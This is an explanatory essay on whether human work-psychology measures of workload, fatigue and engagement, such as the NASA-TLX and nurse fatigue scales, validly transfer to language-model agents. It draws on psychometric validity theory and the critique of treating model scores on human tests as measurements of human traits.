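# Is the psychology of human work performance a sound basis for measuring states in software agents?

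## Work psychology, measurement and software agents: the basics

Work psychology measures conditions such as workload, fatigue, stress and engagement in people doing a job. Some researchers and developers now apply the same measures to software agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. Whether the measures also work for agents matters in practice because developers want other programs to act on the results.

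Suppose an agent, partway through a long job, returns the status "workload 38, calm-satisfied". A scheduling program compares this with the status of other agents and hands this one the next task. Unratified's *The Routing Problem* (2026), a blog post that a software agent wrote, describes nearly this arrangement. Its sample status message gives a workload of 0.38 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The message is part of a specification for computing such figures from counts of tool calls, errors and the like, without ratings from anyone.

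Most people know how to find out whether a thermometer reading of 38 is wrong, but it is much less clear how to check the 38 in that status. It might mean 38 percent of some capacity, but then somebody has to name the capacity. If the agent does the next task badly, the figure may have been wrong, or the task may just have been hard. "Calm-satisfied" is even harder to check, because it could be a label for a range of numbers, a prediction that the agent will not rush, or a claim that something is pleased. The scheduler needs only the prediction, but it receives words whose meaning psychologists worked out by studying people.

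### Three fields that measure people at work

Human factors is the study of how people perform with machines and how to design work to fit people. The definition in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF E* gives the field two goals, human well-being and the performance of the whole system. Elliott (2021), in *Engineering Psychology*, traces much of the profession to the Second World War, when psychologists investigated why some planes were harder to fly and crashed more often than others.

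Workload is the field's standard example of a measured state, and the word already has two uses. *Fundamentals of Human Factors*, a textbook chapter, defines cognitive workload as the mental effort a task requires, which sounds like a property of the task. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* uses the word for what a person experiences. It draws on 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation, in which people evaluated ten workload-related factors. The resulting questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, consists of six ratings of the workload a person experienced, so two pilots can fly the same approach and rate it differently without either being mistaken. A figure computed from an agent's tool calls may also be called workload, but it isn't based on anyone's rating of their own experience.

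Industrial-organizational (I/O) psychology studies people's selection, performance, motivation and strain in jobs. SIOP, the field's professional society in the United States, describes it in *What Is I-O Psychology?* as the scientific study of well-being and performance in work settings. One state the field measures is work engagement, which *The measurement of work engagement with a short questionnaire* defines as a positive, work-related state of fulfillment marked by vigor, dedication and absorption. That study used data from 14,521 people in ten countries to cut an existing questionnaire from 17 items to nine.

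Both fields take their methods from psychometrics, which Francis Galton described in 1879 as "the art of imposing measurement and number upon operations of the mind", a definition the Psychometric Society still quotes. Psychometricians study how attributes that nobody can observe directly relate to observable answers and test results. Borsboom and Molenaar (2015) acknowledge in *Psychometrics* that the field's statistical models include a variable that stands for the attribute, but no psychological theory of it. A researcher can therefore fit such a model to an agent's answers as easily as to a nurse's, but a good fit would not establish what the answers reflect.

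### Building a measurement from three fatigue items

The attribute is called a construct, and the observable signs of it are its indicators. Take fatigue in nurses. At the end of a 12-hour shift, each nurse marks three statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

1. I feel exhausted.
2. I have little energy left.
3. I have plenty of energy for family or friends.

This short scale is made up for illustration, but its content comes from the Occupational Fatigue Exhaustion Recovery scale (OFER), a 15-item questionnaire that *Night Shifts and Occupational Fatigue Among Nurses Who Work 12-Hour-Shifts in Jeddah* used to survey hospital nurses. The OFER has five items each on acute fatigue, chronic fatigue and recovery between shifts.

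Scoring turns the three marks into one number. The third statement runs the opposite way, so its mark counts as 6 minus the answer. A nurse who marks 5, 4 and 2 gets 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 points out of a possible 18, or 72 on a scale from 0 to 100. The real questionnaire is scored the same way. In *Investigation of the Level and Factors Influencing Emergency Department Nurses Fatigue*, researchers add the five items of a subscale, divide by 30 and multiply by 100. Because of the reversed item, somebody who marks 6 for everything without reading gets 67 instead of 100. A score of 72 places this nurse above one who scored 50, by a convention about adding up marks, but it does not mean the nurse is "72 percent tired".

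Reliability is the consistency of the scores. In the standard account, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E, and

reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X.

If the nurses' true scores have a variance of 300 and the errors add 100, reliability is 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75. Researchers can't observe true scores, so they estimate this ratio, often from how strongly the items correlate with one another. For k items with an average correlation r, a common estimate (the standardized form of Cronbach's alpha) is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Three items that correlate at 0.5 give 0.75. Fifteen items with the same correlation give 0.94, so adding items raises the estimate even if the individual items are no better.

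*Research progress on assessment tools related to occupational fatigue in nurses* (Zeng, Zhou and Liu, 2024) lists alphas for many fatigue scales. The OFER has an alpha of 0.85, while the four items on reduced motivation in a Chinese version of another scale have an alpha of only 0.476. Short scales can still do well. Wilmar Schaufeli's *New publication on the 3-item Work Engagement Scale* reports that three engagement items share 86–92 percent of their variance with the nine-item version across five national samples. Some of that overlap is built in, because the nine-item version includes those three items.

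Strictly, as Borsboom and Molenaar point out, a reliability coefficient describes scores in a particular population, so an alpha of 0.85 among nurses is no evidence of reliability among agents. A formula applied twice to the same activity log gives the same number, but this kind of reliability would hold even if the number were meaningless.

Validity is whether a scale measures what it is supposed to measure. Theorists still dispute what that definition amounts to, but one common kind of evidence is how scores change with other measures. In *Tracking daily fatigue fluctuations in multiple sclerosis*, patients rated their fatigue at the moment of asking. When their ratings went up, their ratings of being energetic and alert went down (coefficients of −0.53 and −0.47), while the link with anxiety was weak (0.18). This is roughly what one would want from a measure of fatigue rather than general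 misery. A scale can fail this test and still be internally consistent. Zeng and colleagues report an alpha of 0.88 to 0.90 for the Fatigue Scale-14 but note that it cannot properly distinguish chronic fatigue from depression.

Evidence of fatigue can also come from outside the questionnaire. Thompson (2019), in *Does work-induced fatigue accumulate across three compressed 12 hour shifts*, tested 26 nurses and aides before a run of shifts, after the first and after the third. In a five-minute vigilance test, average reaction time got worse after one shift and worse again after three. Lapses of attention had also increased by the end of the third. Thompson used such tests because employees can easily manipulate their own reports. The study had no comparison group of people who stayed off work, and slow reactions can have other causes, so reaction time is an indicator of fatigue, not a direct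 measure of it. But if scores on the three items rose along with reaction time, the case for reading them as fatigue would be much stronger than if it rested on the items alone.

### State, trait, ability and output

A state changes within one person over time, while a trait is a lasting difference between people. Small changes in wording determine which one a question measures. The nurses in *Stressors, Appraisal of Stressors, Experienced Stress and Cardiac Response* rated how they felt "now", about every 90 minutes over two shifts. The 234 Italian workers in *Occupational Fatigue* judged statements such as "I usually feel exhausted when I get home from work" based on the last few months. A high score on the second kind of question could mean that someone has had a tiring few months or that they are always tired.

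Even asking people how they feel now does not isolate their momentary state. In *How the Lagged and Accumulated Effects of Stress, Coping, and Tasks Affect*, Martínez-Zaragoza, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2020) had 96 nurses rate their fatigue on a phone about five times a shift for five consecutive shifts, by marking a picture of a battery that ranged from full to empty. Fatigue rose during the shift, and rose faster in the evening and at night. About 42 percent of the variation was between nurses, and the rest was within the same nurse from one moment to another. Because fatigue was measured with a single item, we can't tell how much of the variation within nurses was real change and how much was noise in how they marked the picture.

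Ability is also a separate concept, meaning what a nurse can do under good conditions. Output is what the nurse actually did, such as medication rounds completed or errors made. A tired expert may well outperform a rested beginner, and nobody gets much done on a quiet ward. People under strain can also keep their output steady for a while by trying harder, so their workload rises but their output doesn't change. A fall in output is therefore at most an indicator of fatigue, and a poor one until somebody has ruled out other explanations.

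The same four-way split applies to agents. A benchmark score is evidence of ability and the number of support tickets an agent closed is output, but neither is a state. If an agent fails at step 200 of a job, its condition may have changed since step 1, or step 200 may simply be harder. As for traits, a person's personality score is the result of a measurement, whereas the scheme in Unratified's *The Vocabulary Problem* (2026) treats personality as a setting. The developers began with an agreeableness of 0.35, found that the agent's behavior did not match, and revised the number to 0.65. This may be a sensible way to keep a description accurate, but a number adjusted to fit the agent's behavior cannot explain that behavior.

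### What a language-model agent consists of

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment. The program around the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random selection, called sampling, two runs from the same starting point can end in different answers even if the agent's condition was the same beforehand.

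An agent is such a model run in a loop by a program. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, for example to open a file or run a command, the program carries out this tool call and adds the result to the text. The whole text must fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can take into account at once. On a long job the window fills up, and many programs then drop or summarize the older parts. Some agents also write memory notes, which are files that a later session can load. A reset empties the window and starts again with the same weights and whatever notes the program supplies.

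With the weights fixed, the model's condition can change between step 1 and step 200 only through the text in the window. The model's intermediate calculations depend on the text and the weights, so they don't store anything extra. Three hundred tool calls therefore don't wear the model out. If an agent does worse after them, the cause is either what those calls left in the window, such as old errors and abandoned plans, or something outside the model, such as harder work or a broken tool.

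Unratified asserts that a window at 78 percent of capacity measurably degrades the quality of responses, but gives no measurement. Even if that is right, the cause could be what the window contains rather than how full it is, since one long, clean document and a pile of failed attempts can fill the same share. Developers have a big advantage here over researchers who study nurses, because they can save the text at step 200, load it into ten copies of the agent, and give each copy a different next task.

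### What the human measures take for granted

Questionnaires for workers rest on facts so ordinary that their authors seldom needed to state them. At least five may fail for an agent.

- Workers have a body. Eight of the 14 items of the Fatigue Scale-14 concern physical fatigue, and Thompson's tests included leg strength and jump height. For a program, these items have nothing to refer to, and dropping them leaves a different scale whose properties nobody has checked.

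- Workers sleep and recover. Pi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nurses’ occupational fatigue level and risk factors*, pooled 28 studies with 13,290 nurses and found average scores of 64 for acute fatigue, 53 for chronic fatigue and 47 for recovery between shifts, all out of 100. The third number presupposes that time off restores people gradually and often incompletely. An agent left idle overnight with the same text in its window is in exactly the same condition in the morning. A reset, on the other hand, clears everything at once, including what the agent had learned about the job.

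- Workers remember last week. Some fatigue scales cover the past week or two, and the Italian study asked about months. After a reset, an agent has only its notes to go on, if it has any, and its answer about last week is text composed from those notes or from nothing. Unratified rejects self-report for agents on related grounds, that an agent's account of itself reflects the current contents of its context. Questions about "now" avoid the problem of missing memories, but not that objection.

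- Workers have a stake in the outcome. One of the main theories behind this research, the effort-reward imbalance model, attributes exhaustion to high effort with too little pay or recognition in return. Martínez-Zaragoza and colleagues found that nurses' fatigue depended on earlier reward as well as on effort. It is hard to say what would count as pay for an agent. Unratified concedes that its engagement score lacks "meaning, personal stakes, hedonic tone", which is most of what the human definition of engagement contains. The "satisfied" in "calm-satisfied" has the same difficulty, and "workload 38" perhaps does not.

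- One name means one individual. Nurse 17 on Monday is the same person as nurse 17 on Friday, and is on one ward at a time. A single agent name can cover twenty sessions running at once, or a new model that the developer swapped in on Wednesday. This reaches into the arithmetic, because reliability in the standard account compares the true differences among respondents with the error in their scores. Ninety-six nurses are 96 respondents. Ninety-six copies of one model, given the same text, have no true differences among them at all, and whatever spread their answers show comes from sampling.

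## What a claim about an agent's state can mean

How much those five differences matter depends on what calling an agent overloaded means. Suppose a program uses a made-up formula to compute a workload figure, w, from an agent's log. It averages the share of the context window in use and the share of the last 20 tool calls that failed, and reports "overloaded" when w is above 0.8. If the window is 92 percent full and 15 of the last 20 calls failed, w is (0.92 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.835, so the program reports "overloaded". People could interpret that report in at least three ways, and evidence that settles whether one interpretation is correct may not settle the others.

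### Label, functional state and experience

On the label reading, "overloaded" is shorthand for "w is above 0.8". Someone who calls an agent overloaded in this sense is committed only to the log being accurate and the arithmetic correct. Miscounted tool calls would refute the claim, but an excellent performance on the next task would not, because the definition doesn't cover the next task. The speaker may add that agents above 0.8 fail more often afterwards than agents below it. This extra claim is useful and fairly easy to check, but it could be true even if the agents above 0.8 shared no underlying condition.

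On the functional reading, overload is an internal condition that makes an agent behave in some of the ways an overloaded person does, whether or not the agent feels anything. In a software agent, that condition has to come from the text in the context window. The claim might be that a window full of failed attempts makes the model skip checks and drop instructions, even on tasks unrelated to the failures. This could be false in several ways. The failures might come from a broken tool, in which case a fresh agent with an empty window would fail just as often. Deleting the failed attempts might not change the model's behavior. Or the skipped checks and dropped instructions might have separate causes, in which case there would be no single condition to call overload.

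With a broken tool, w is still 0.835, so the label is correct even though nothing is unusual about the agent. Conversely, an agent with a short window and two contradictory instructions might be skipping checks just as the functional reading describes while w is 0.2.

A claim that an agent is strained can mean that it feels strained. This experience reading implies that the agent is conscious, and it is hard to say what would refute it. An agent may write "I'm overwhelmed" without being in that state, because the model learned from people who wrote such things in similar situations (the persona explanation). Denials of strain are no better as evidence, since developers can train a model to produce them. A well-supported theory of consciousness that ruled out such programs would count against the claim, but researchers have not agreed on one.

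### Operationalism and the hunger example

The label reading is an instance of operationalism, the view that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the view famous in 1927, and the human factors researcher Joost de Winter has defended an operational reading of workload in people. Operationalism is attractive because nobody has to speculate about hidden attributes.

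The standard objection is that scientists who use a concept nearly always mean more by it than the procedure for measuring it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use the example of hunger defined as the time since an animal last ate. A researcher who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues would reject this definition because it leaves out how much energy the animal has used. Two dogs fed at noon would count as equally hungry at six even if one had spent the afternoon running. The figure w has the same problem, because it measures how full the window is but not what fills it.

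Operationalism also makes disagreement difficult. If a developer changes the weight on the window from a half to a third, the new figure, strictly speaking, measures something different. Two developers with different formulas could then never disagree about whether an agent is overloaded, because each would be talking about their own formula, yet people who use the term "overloaded" clearly want to be able to disagree about it.

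A defender can answer by dropping the word and reporting w. That works, and it is probably the best policy for many purposes, but anyone who keeps the word has to defend the choice. *Clarifying the concept of validity* proposes that validity is the degree to which the variable a test measures corresponds to a concept of everyday language. On that account, a developer can get the arithmetic right and still give the result the wrong name. "Overloaded" is easier to defend than "calm-satisfied" because engineers already use it, with no psychological meaning, for circuits and servers when demand exceeds capacity. "Calm-satisfied" has no such ordinary use for machines.

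### When a score measures something

Cronbach and Meehl proposed the nomological network as a way to justify claims that go beyond the procedure. It is a set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable things. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. X needs no interpretation if it is used only to predict sweating, but if it measures proneness to anxiety, other predictions should hold too. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which makes it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that X measures academic aspiration.

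A network for overload in agents might predict that overload rises with the number of active instructions, leads to skipped checks on unrelated tasks, and doesn't depend on whether the job concerns tax or chemistry. Cronbach and Meehl also allow a more modest kind of construct, which summarizes behaviors that occur together and predicts that other behaviors will occur with them. In this sense, "overloaded" means more than it does as a label, but it doesn't yet identify a cause.

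Correlations can match expectations for the wrong reason. A hard job can by itself produce a long window, failed calls and a bad next step, so several of the expected correlations would appear even if no agent were ever overloaded. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a condition that rules this out. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. They argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

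By that standard, w is a doubtful measure of overload even if overload is real. A full window is supposed to cause overload, but overload doesn't fill the window, so half of the formula records a suspected cause. Only the failed calls could be an effect. A forecaster can predict rain well from air pressure and humidity without measuring any rain. Similarly, w might be a good estimate of the risk of overload, but checking this would require a separate measure of overload.

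Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. Whether that meaning carries over from one group to another is an empirical question. Messick uses "score" broadly enough to cover attributes of objects and institutions, so the theory doesn't apply only to people. In this theory, a score can go wrong by leaving out part of the construct or by picking up something irrelevant, as w does with broken tools. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *The argument-based approach to validity* about health questionnaires, where people still ask for a "valid measure" as if validity were a property of the questionnaire.

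None of this tells a developer which evidence to collect first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, suggests writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the decision, and then testing its most doubtful steps. If a scheduler withholds the next task from the agent that scored 0.835, the reasoning might go like this:

1. The log is correct.
2. A w above 0.8 indicates that the agent is in an overloaded condition.
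3. The condition will last into the next task.
4. It will make this agent do worse on that task than another available agent would.

Step 3 fails if the program resets the window between tasks, which a developer can check in a minute. Step 2 is much harder to check. A developer can avoid it by claiming directly that agents with a high w do badly on their next task, but that claim no longer explains why. Kane worries that people without such an outline will collect whatever evidence is convenient, and will make fast progress without knowing where they are heading. A correlation between w and another figure from the same log would be evidence of this kind.

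Theorists also disagree about whether usefulness is part of validity. Messick includes the consequences of using a score. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, support for a score's meaning and support for its use. Separating them seems safer for agents. If a scheduler saves money by using w, that is a reason to keep using it, but very little evidence that agents with a high w are in a particular condition.

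### The "ontological error"

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) presents the best-developed case against borrowing human measures. It begins with a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot had died. The paper argues that treating a language model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait, without first showing that the test works for models, is a similar mistake, an "ontological error". Its main examples are personality and intelligence, but the reasoning applies equally to a workload questionnaire.

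Using a human psychological test on a software agent can go wrong in two ways. The first is what Sühr and colleagues call population mismatch. Psychologists choose and check test items using answers from a defined group, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model does not belong to that group. The second is construct mismatch, where the attribute itself may not apply to an agent because psychologists abstracted it from the behavior of people with bodies and social lives. If agents rate effort near the top of the scale whatever they are doing, that could be a population mismatch, and researchers might repair it by studying how agents use the scale. But recalibrating the scale won't help if nothing in an agent corresponds to a human pilot's ability to exert effort or hold it back.

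The formal version of the worry uses a simple model of how somebody answers item i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the respondent's true level of the attribute, αᵢ is the expected answer when that level is zero, λᵢ is how much the expected answer changes with each unit of ξ, and εᵢ is noise. Measurement invariance means that equal levels of ξ give the same distribution of answers in both groups. Suppose that for the item "I feel exhausted", rated from 0 to 6, nurses have α = 1 and λ = 0.8, while agents have α = 3 and λ = 0.1. Nurses with a fatigue level of 2 will give an average rating of 2.6. Agents with no fatigue will give an average rating of 3, and so appear more tired than the nurses.

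A weaker form of invariance still allows some comparisons. If λ were 0.8 in both groups and only α differed, we couldn't compare an agent's level of fatigue with a nurse's, but one more unit of fatigue would raise the expected answer by 0.8 in both groups. We could therefore compare how much fatigue rises over a nurse's shift with how much it rises over an agent's long job.

Sühr and colleagues also object that many studies were very unlikely to produce evidence against the trait. They quote Meehl, who wanted theories "subjected to grave danger". One example is the finding that a model's average personality scores resemble those of people. Human averages in one reference sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that gives the same answer to every item will score exactly 3 on any scale where half the items are reversed, so it will look like a fairly ordinary person.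 Fatigue scores have the same weakness. On a balanced scale from 0 to 100, an agent that gives the same answer to every item scores 50, three points from the average chronic fatigue score that Pi and colleagues found among nurses.

A claim about overload is seriously tested when a researcher predicts a result that is unlikely unless the claim is true. For example, the researcher could predict that an agent will skip a required check on an unrelated task twice as often after 40 failed calls as after 40 successful calls of the same total length, and that deleting the failures will bring the rate back down. Neither a full context window alone nor a habit of choosing the middle of a scale could produce this difference.

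"Ontological" is too strong a word for this argument. It suggests that the attribute is absent, but the argument shows only that a score on an unchecked test is poor evidence either way. Sühr and colleagues grant that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. The heart monitor example is persuasive because everyone already knows what is inside a robot arm. If the robot had a pump that circulated coolant, the pump would do part of a heart's job, but a monitor made for human wrists would probably still give meaningless readings.

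### The case for transfer

The coolant pump example relies on functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, not by what it is made of. If overload is whatever state results from too many demands and then degrades performance in a characteristic way, an agent without a body could be overloaded.

In their networks, Cronbach and Meehl also allow one construct to apply to very different systems. They point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although no single procedure measures both, because one theory connects the two. By analogy, a questionnaire for pilots and an experiment on agents could measure the same construct without sharing a single item. But work psychologists have no theory of overload as exact as the physicists' theory of temperature. Whether a system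 qualifies as overloaded also depends on how finely one describes the role that overload plays. On a coarse description, a web server qualifies. If the role includes wanting to stop and recovering with rest, agents probably don't. Functionalism shows that a program could be overloaded but gives no evidence that any program is.

Researchers in machine psychology look for such evidence by running psychological experiments on language models. The best-known cases show why they need to vary the experiments. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recounts a report that GPT-4, now an old model, solved false-belief tasks about as well as a six-year-old child. These tasks test whether somebody can work out that another person believes something untrue. In a later variant, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to 0 when the object was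 on a box instead of in it. So a test designed for children produced a claim that changing a preposition could refute, which is roughly what Sühr and colleagues ask for. This also suggests that human tests are a reasonable source of hypotheses, even if their scores mean little at first.

Lin uses a dual-validity framework to assess whether an instrument measures its construct and whether an experiment shows what caused what. He requires more evidence for more ambitious claims, but doesn't ask whether human constructs transfer in general. The table applies his four kinds of claim to overload.

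| Role of the model, in Lin's scheme | What the claim would be | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | The model can sort other agents' logs into overloaded and not overloaded | Agreement with human coders or a trusted standard, on logs not used to write the prompt |
| Evaluation target | The agent shows a stable pattern that fits the description "overloaded" | Consistent scores across repetitions and rewordings, items that relate as the theory predicts, and suitable links with other measures |
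| Human simulator | Agents' answers match those of overloaded workers in aggregate | Data from a defined human population, and invariance before anyone compares scores directly |
| Cognitive model | The agent's overload arises from processes built like the human ones | Interventions on the model's internals, besides the evidence about behavior |

The functional reading falls between two rows. On this reading, an internal condition causes the behavior, which is more than a stable pattern, but the underlying process need not resemble a person's. Claims of this kind therefore seem to need some causal evidence, even though Lin requires interventions on the internals only for cognitive models. No row covers experience. Lin also advises researchers to rename or refine a construct that fails, and warns against the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.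 A developer could follow this advice by calling w "context and error load".

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), of the company Evolutionairy AI, go further toward a psychology made for agents. They describe two opposite errors. Artificial Mind Blindness means dismissing psychological organization in a system because it isn't biological, and Artificial Mind Projection means inferring a humanlike inner life from fluent behavior. To avoid both, they would treat agents as "psychometric subjects" without deciding whether they are psychological subjects in the human sense. Measurement would produce a profile for each version of an agent, covering such things as whether its confidence matches its accuracy, how easily users can mislead it, and how well it uses tools.

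Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say their constructs require only statistical regularities in behavior. This reasonably sets aside the experience reading, but it doesn't avoid the functional one. They also treat a model's false statement as a possible sign of weak source monitoring or of pressure to be helpful, which are hidden causes that would need evidence of their own. Most of the profile also describes traits rather than states. The entries on drift and stability across contexts would be of some help to a scheduler checking whether an agent has got worse since step 1, but the rest would not help much.

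Another reply is that a questionnaire can fail even when the state it is meant to measure is present. Language models' answers to human questionnaires often don't fit the expected structure, and much of the misfit comes from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale regardless of the item. But if a nurse marks 6 for every item, the questionnaire has failed to measure exhaustion, and the nurse may still be exhausted. Sühr and colleagues accept the general point, since they say that a failure of invariance can mean either that the test is flawed or that the construct differs between the groups.

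Strict invariance may be too much to ask in any case. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews a dispute about this among survey researchers. Several, including Christian Welzel, who created one of the value indexes the benchmark draws on, consider the requirement excessive for comparing cultures. Others reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Welzel's index lacks invariance across countries, so requiring it would also rule out some well-known comparisons between people. In the benchmark, twenty models largely kept their rank order across roles and topics, even where their scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale. That stability might be enough for a scheduler that only needs to rank agents, although a stable ranking doesn't show what the models differ in.

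If researchers blame the questionnaire for every poor result, no result can count against the construct. Cronbach and Meehl concede that when a predicted correlation fails to appear, that failure alone doesn't show whether the test or the idea behind it is at fault. They also say that a researcher can't maintain the claim after recurrent negative results. Anyone who blames the instrument should therefore propose a better one and say in advance what results it would have to produce.

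### Which readings the objection reaches

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the label reading, because nobody gave the agent a human test and w has no human norms to misapply. The complaint about words still applies. Sühr and colleagues advise against defining "machine intelligence" as the amount of computing used to train a model, because readers would bring in their expectations about human intelligence. Defining overload as w could cause the same confusion, though less of it, since people already describe servers as overloaded.

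The objection does apply to a functional claim that rests on questionnaire scores alone. If an agent scores high on the NASA-TLX and someone concludes that it is in the state that a high score indicates in pilots, both kinds of mismatch apply in full. The objection is much weaker against a state that researchers define by its causes and effects in agents and test by experiment. Sühr and colleagues recommend this kind of work. They want constructs made for models, and they note that researchers can change one thing about a model's situation and watch the effect, which psychologists can rarely do with people.

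Some of their difficulties are also specific to traits. Human personality consists of differences between people, so measuring it in models requires a population of models, and it is unclear what that population would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard of about 4,500 models, many of which descend from a few originals. A claim about a state doesn't need such a population, because it compares one agent at step 1 with the same agent at step 200. The sample can consist of saved windows from many different jobs. The conclusion would then hold for that model and those kinds of job, which may be all a developer needs.

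Even a complete answer to Sühr and colleagues would not be enough to establish the experience reading. Suppose researchers recalibrated a workload questionnaire on thousands of agents, found the same structure as in pilots, and confirmed every prediction about skipped checks. They would have excellent evidence of a functional state. Some functionalists would say that a state that played the whole role of felt strain would be felt strain, but skipped checks are a small part of that role. Other philosophers would deny the inference even if the state played the whole role. A better questionnaire cannot settle that disagreement, because both sides expect the same answers from it.

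## How well the constructs work in people

It makes sense to ask how well a human questionnaire works in people before adapting it to agents. Psychologists still disagree about whether workload is a single thing, whether one curve links arousal to performance, and whether burnout differs from depression. Large replications have also cast serious doubt on the idea that a few minutes of self-control use up a limited supply of it. Applying any of these constructs to agents brings in its unsolved problems, in addition to the problems about bodies, memory and copies.

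### From six ratings to a workload score

Hart and Staveland define workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. They admit that no standard exists for a task's "actual" workload, so nobody can compare a rating with it.

To find out what people mean by workload, Hart and Staveland first asked people in many occupations whether each of 19 factors was equivalent to it. For at least 14 of the factors, more than 60 percent said yes. Two people who complain of a heavy workload may therefore be complaining about different things. So Hart and Staveland asked about the parts of workload separately, and chose the parts using 3,461 sets of ratings from 247 people.

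The researchers also dropped fatigue, which correlated only 0.40 with ratings of overall workload. In most of the experiments, they had varied the order of the conditions to cancel out the effects of fatigue, so the low correlation doesn't rule out that work feels harder when people are tired.

In the finished NASA-TLX, a person rates six factors after a task. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of factors, they pick the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a factor is its weight. The table shows invented answers for a pilot who has just landed in bad weather.

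| Scale | Rating (0–100) | Weight (0–5) | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 970 |

The weights always add up to 15, so the pilot's workload is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. Many researchers now skip the pairs and average the ratings, which gives 290 ÷ 6, or about 48. Part of the difference comes from physical demand, which has no weight in the first score but counts for a sixth of the second. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart looked at 29 studies that compared the two methods. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that "it seems you can take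 your pick".

The performance scale can also cause errors because it runs from good to poor, while the others run from low to high. A pilot who thinks a landing went very well should mark 10. If the pilot reads the scale backwards and marks 90, the plain average rises by 13 points even though the workload was the same.

Hart and Staveland tested the questionnaire on six men who did 13 different tasks. The six ratings accounted for 78 to 90 percent of the variation in ratings of overall workload, but the same men gave both, which weakens this as evidence that the questionnaire works. Better evidence comes from a simulated control task, where average workload ratings ranged from 47 to 73 across versions that differed in difficulty. In a separate study, people repeated their ratings after four weeks, and the two sets correlated at 0.83.

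The level of a score is much harder to interpret than a change in it. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review for researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), cites a survey of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42. It also cites two samples of people who did nothing but wait and still scored 12 and 15. A person who scores 38 is therefore fairly typical, but somebody who scores 76 doesn't have twice the workload. Nobody has found the score at which workload becomes too high. Hart thinks researchers are a long way from a "redline" that would hold across tasks, so a developer who sets a threshold for a context window can't take one from the NASA-TLX.

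### Whether the measures of workload agree

Researchers measure workload with ratings, bodily signals such as heart rate, and reaction times on a second task, such as pressing a button at every beep while driving. If these measures all reflect one underlying condition, making the main task harder should change all of them.

*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reports that different measures of people's mental workload often disagree. In one study, workload ratings and data from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. In four sets of simulations of jobs such as running a nuclear plant or operating unmanned vehicles, harder conditions always raised the ratings and at least one bodily measure, but the pattern of bodily changes differed from job to job. Researchers usually take low heart rate variability as a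 sign of high workload, yet in some studies harder tasks increased that variability.

The ratings are also only loosely related to performance. Matthews and colleagues list ten measures of performance on demanding tasks, from samples of 101 to 342 people. The correlations should be negative if people who report more workload do worse. Only four of the ten were clearly negative, and the strongest, −0.35, corresponds to about 12 percent of the variation in performance. In simulated driving, the correlations were 0.00 and 0.02. Part of this modest relationship may come from the performance item, since people often know when they have done badly. That item alone was related to actual performance in seven of the ten cases.

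All of these correlations compare different people, whereas a scheduler would track one agent over time. Matthews and colleagues say that the measures may agree better when researchers compare the same person in different conditions. That is plausible, because two drivers can use the scale differently even if each uses it consistently. So these results cast serious doubt on claims that one driver is more loaded than another, but less doubt on claims that a driver is more loaded now than an hour ago.

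### Workload as a tool for prediction

De Winter places measurements on a continuum. At the representational end, numbers stand for verifiable properties such as mass, while at the operational end they are justified by what they predict. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a quality-of-life scale that mixes health, social support and satisfaction with work, which may have no common cause, though the total could still predict the risk of suicide. De Winter puts workload scales near the operational end, and suspects that the NASA-TLX became dominant because researchers copy what is already popular, not because it predicts best.

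In their published reply, *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, de Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014) agree that workload is an operational concept but object to letting one questionnaire define it. They think of workload as the proportion of a person's capacity that a task takes up. They recommend measuring performance, ratings and, if possible, physiology together, and say that these measures need not correlate, because if they did, one would be enough. For example, if a driver keeps a steady course while reporting more and more effort, the disagreement between performance and ratings shows that the driver is working harder to maintain performance.

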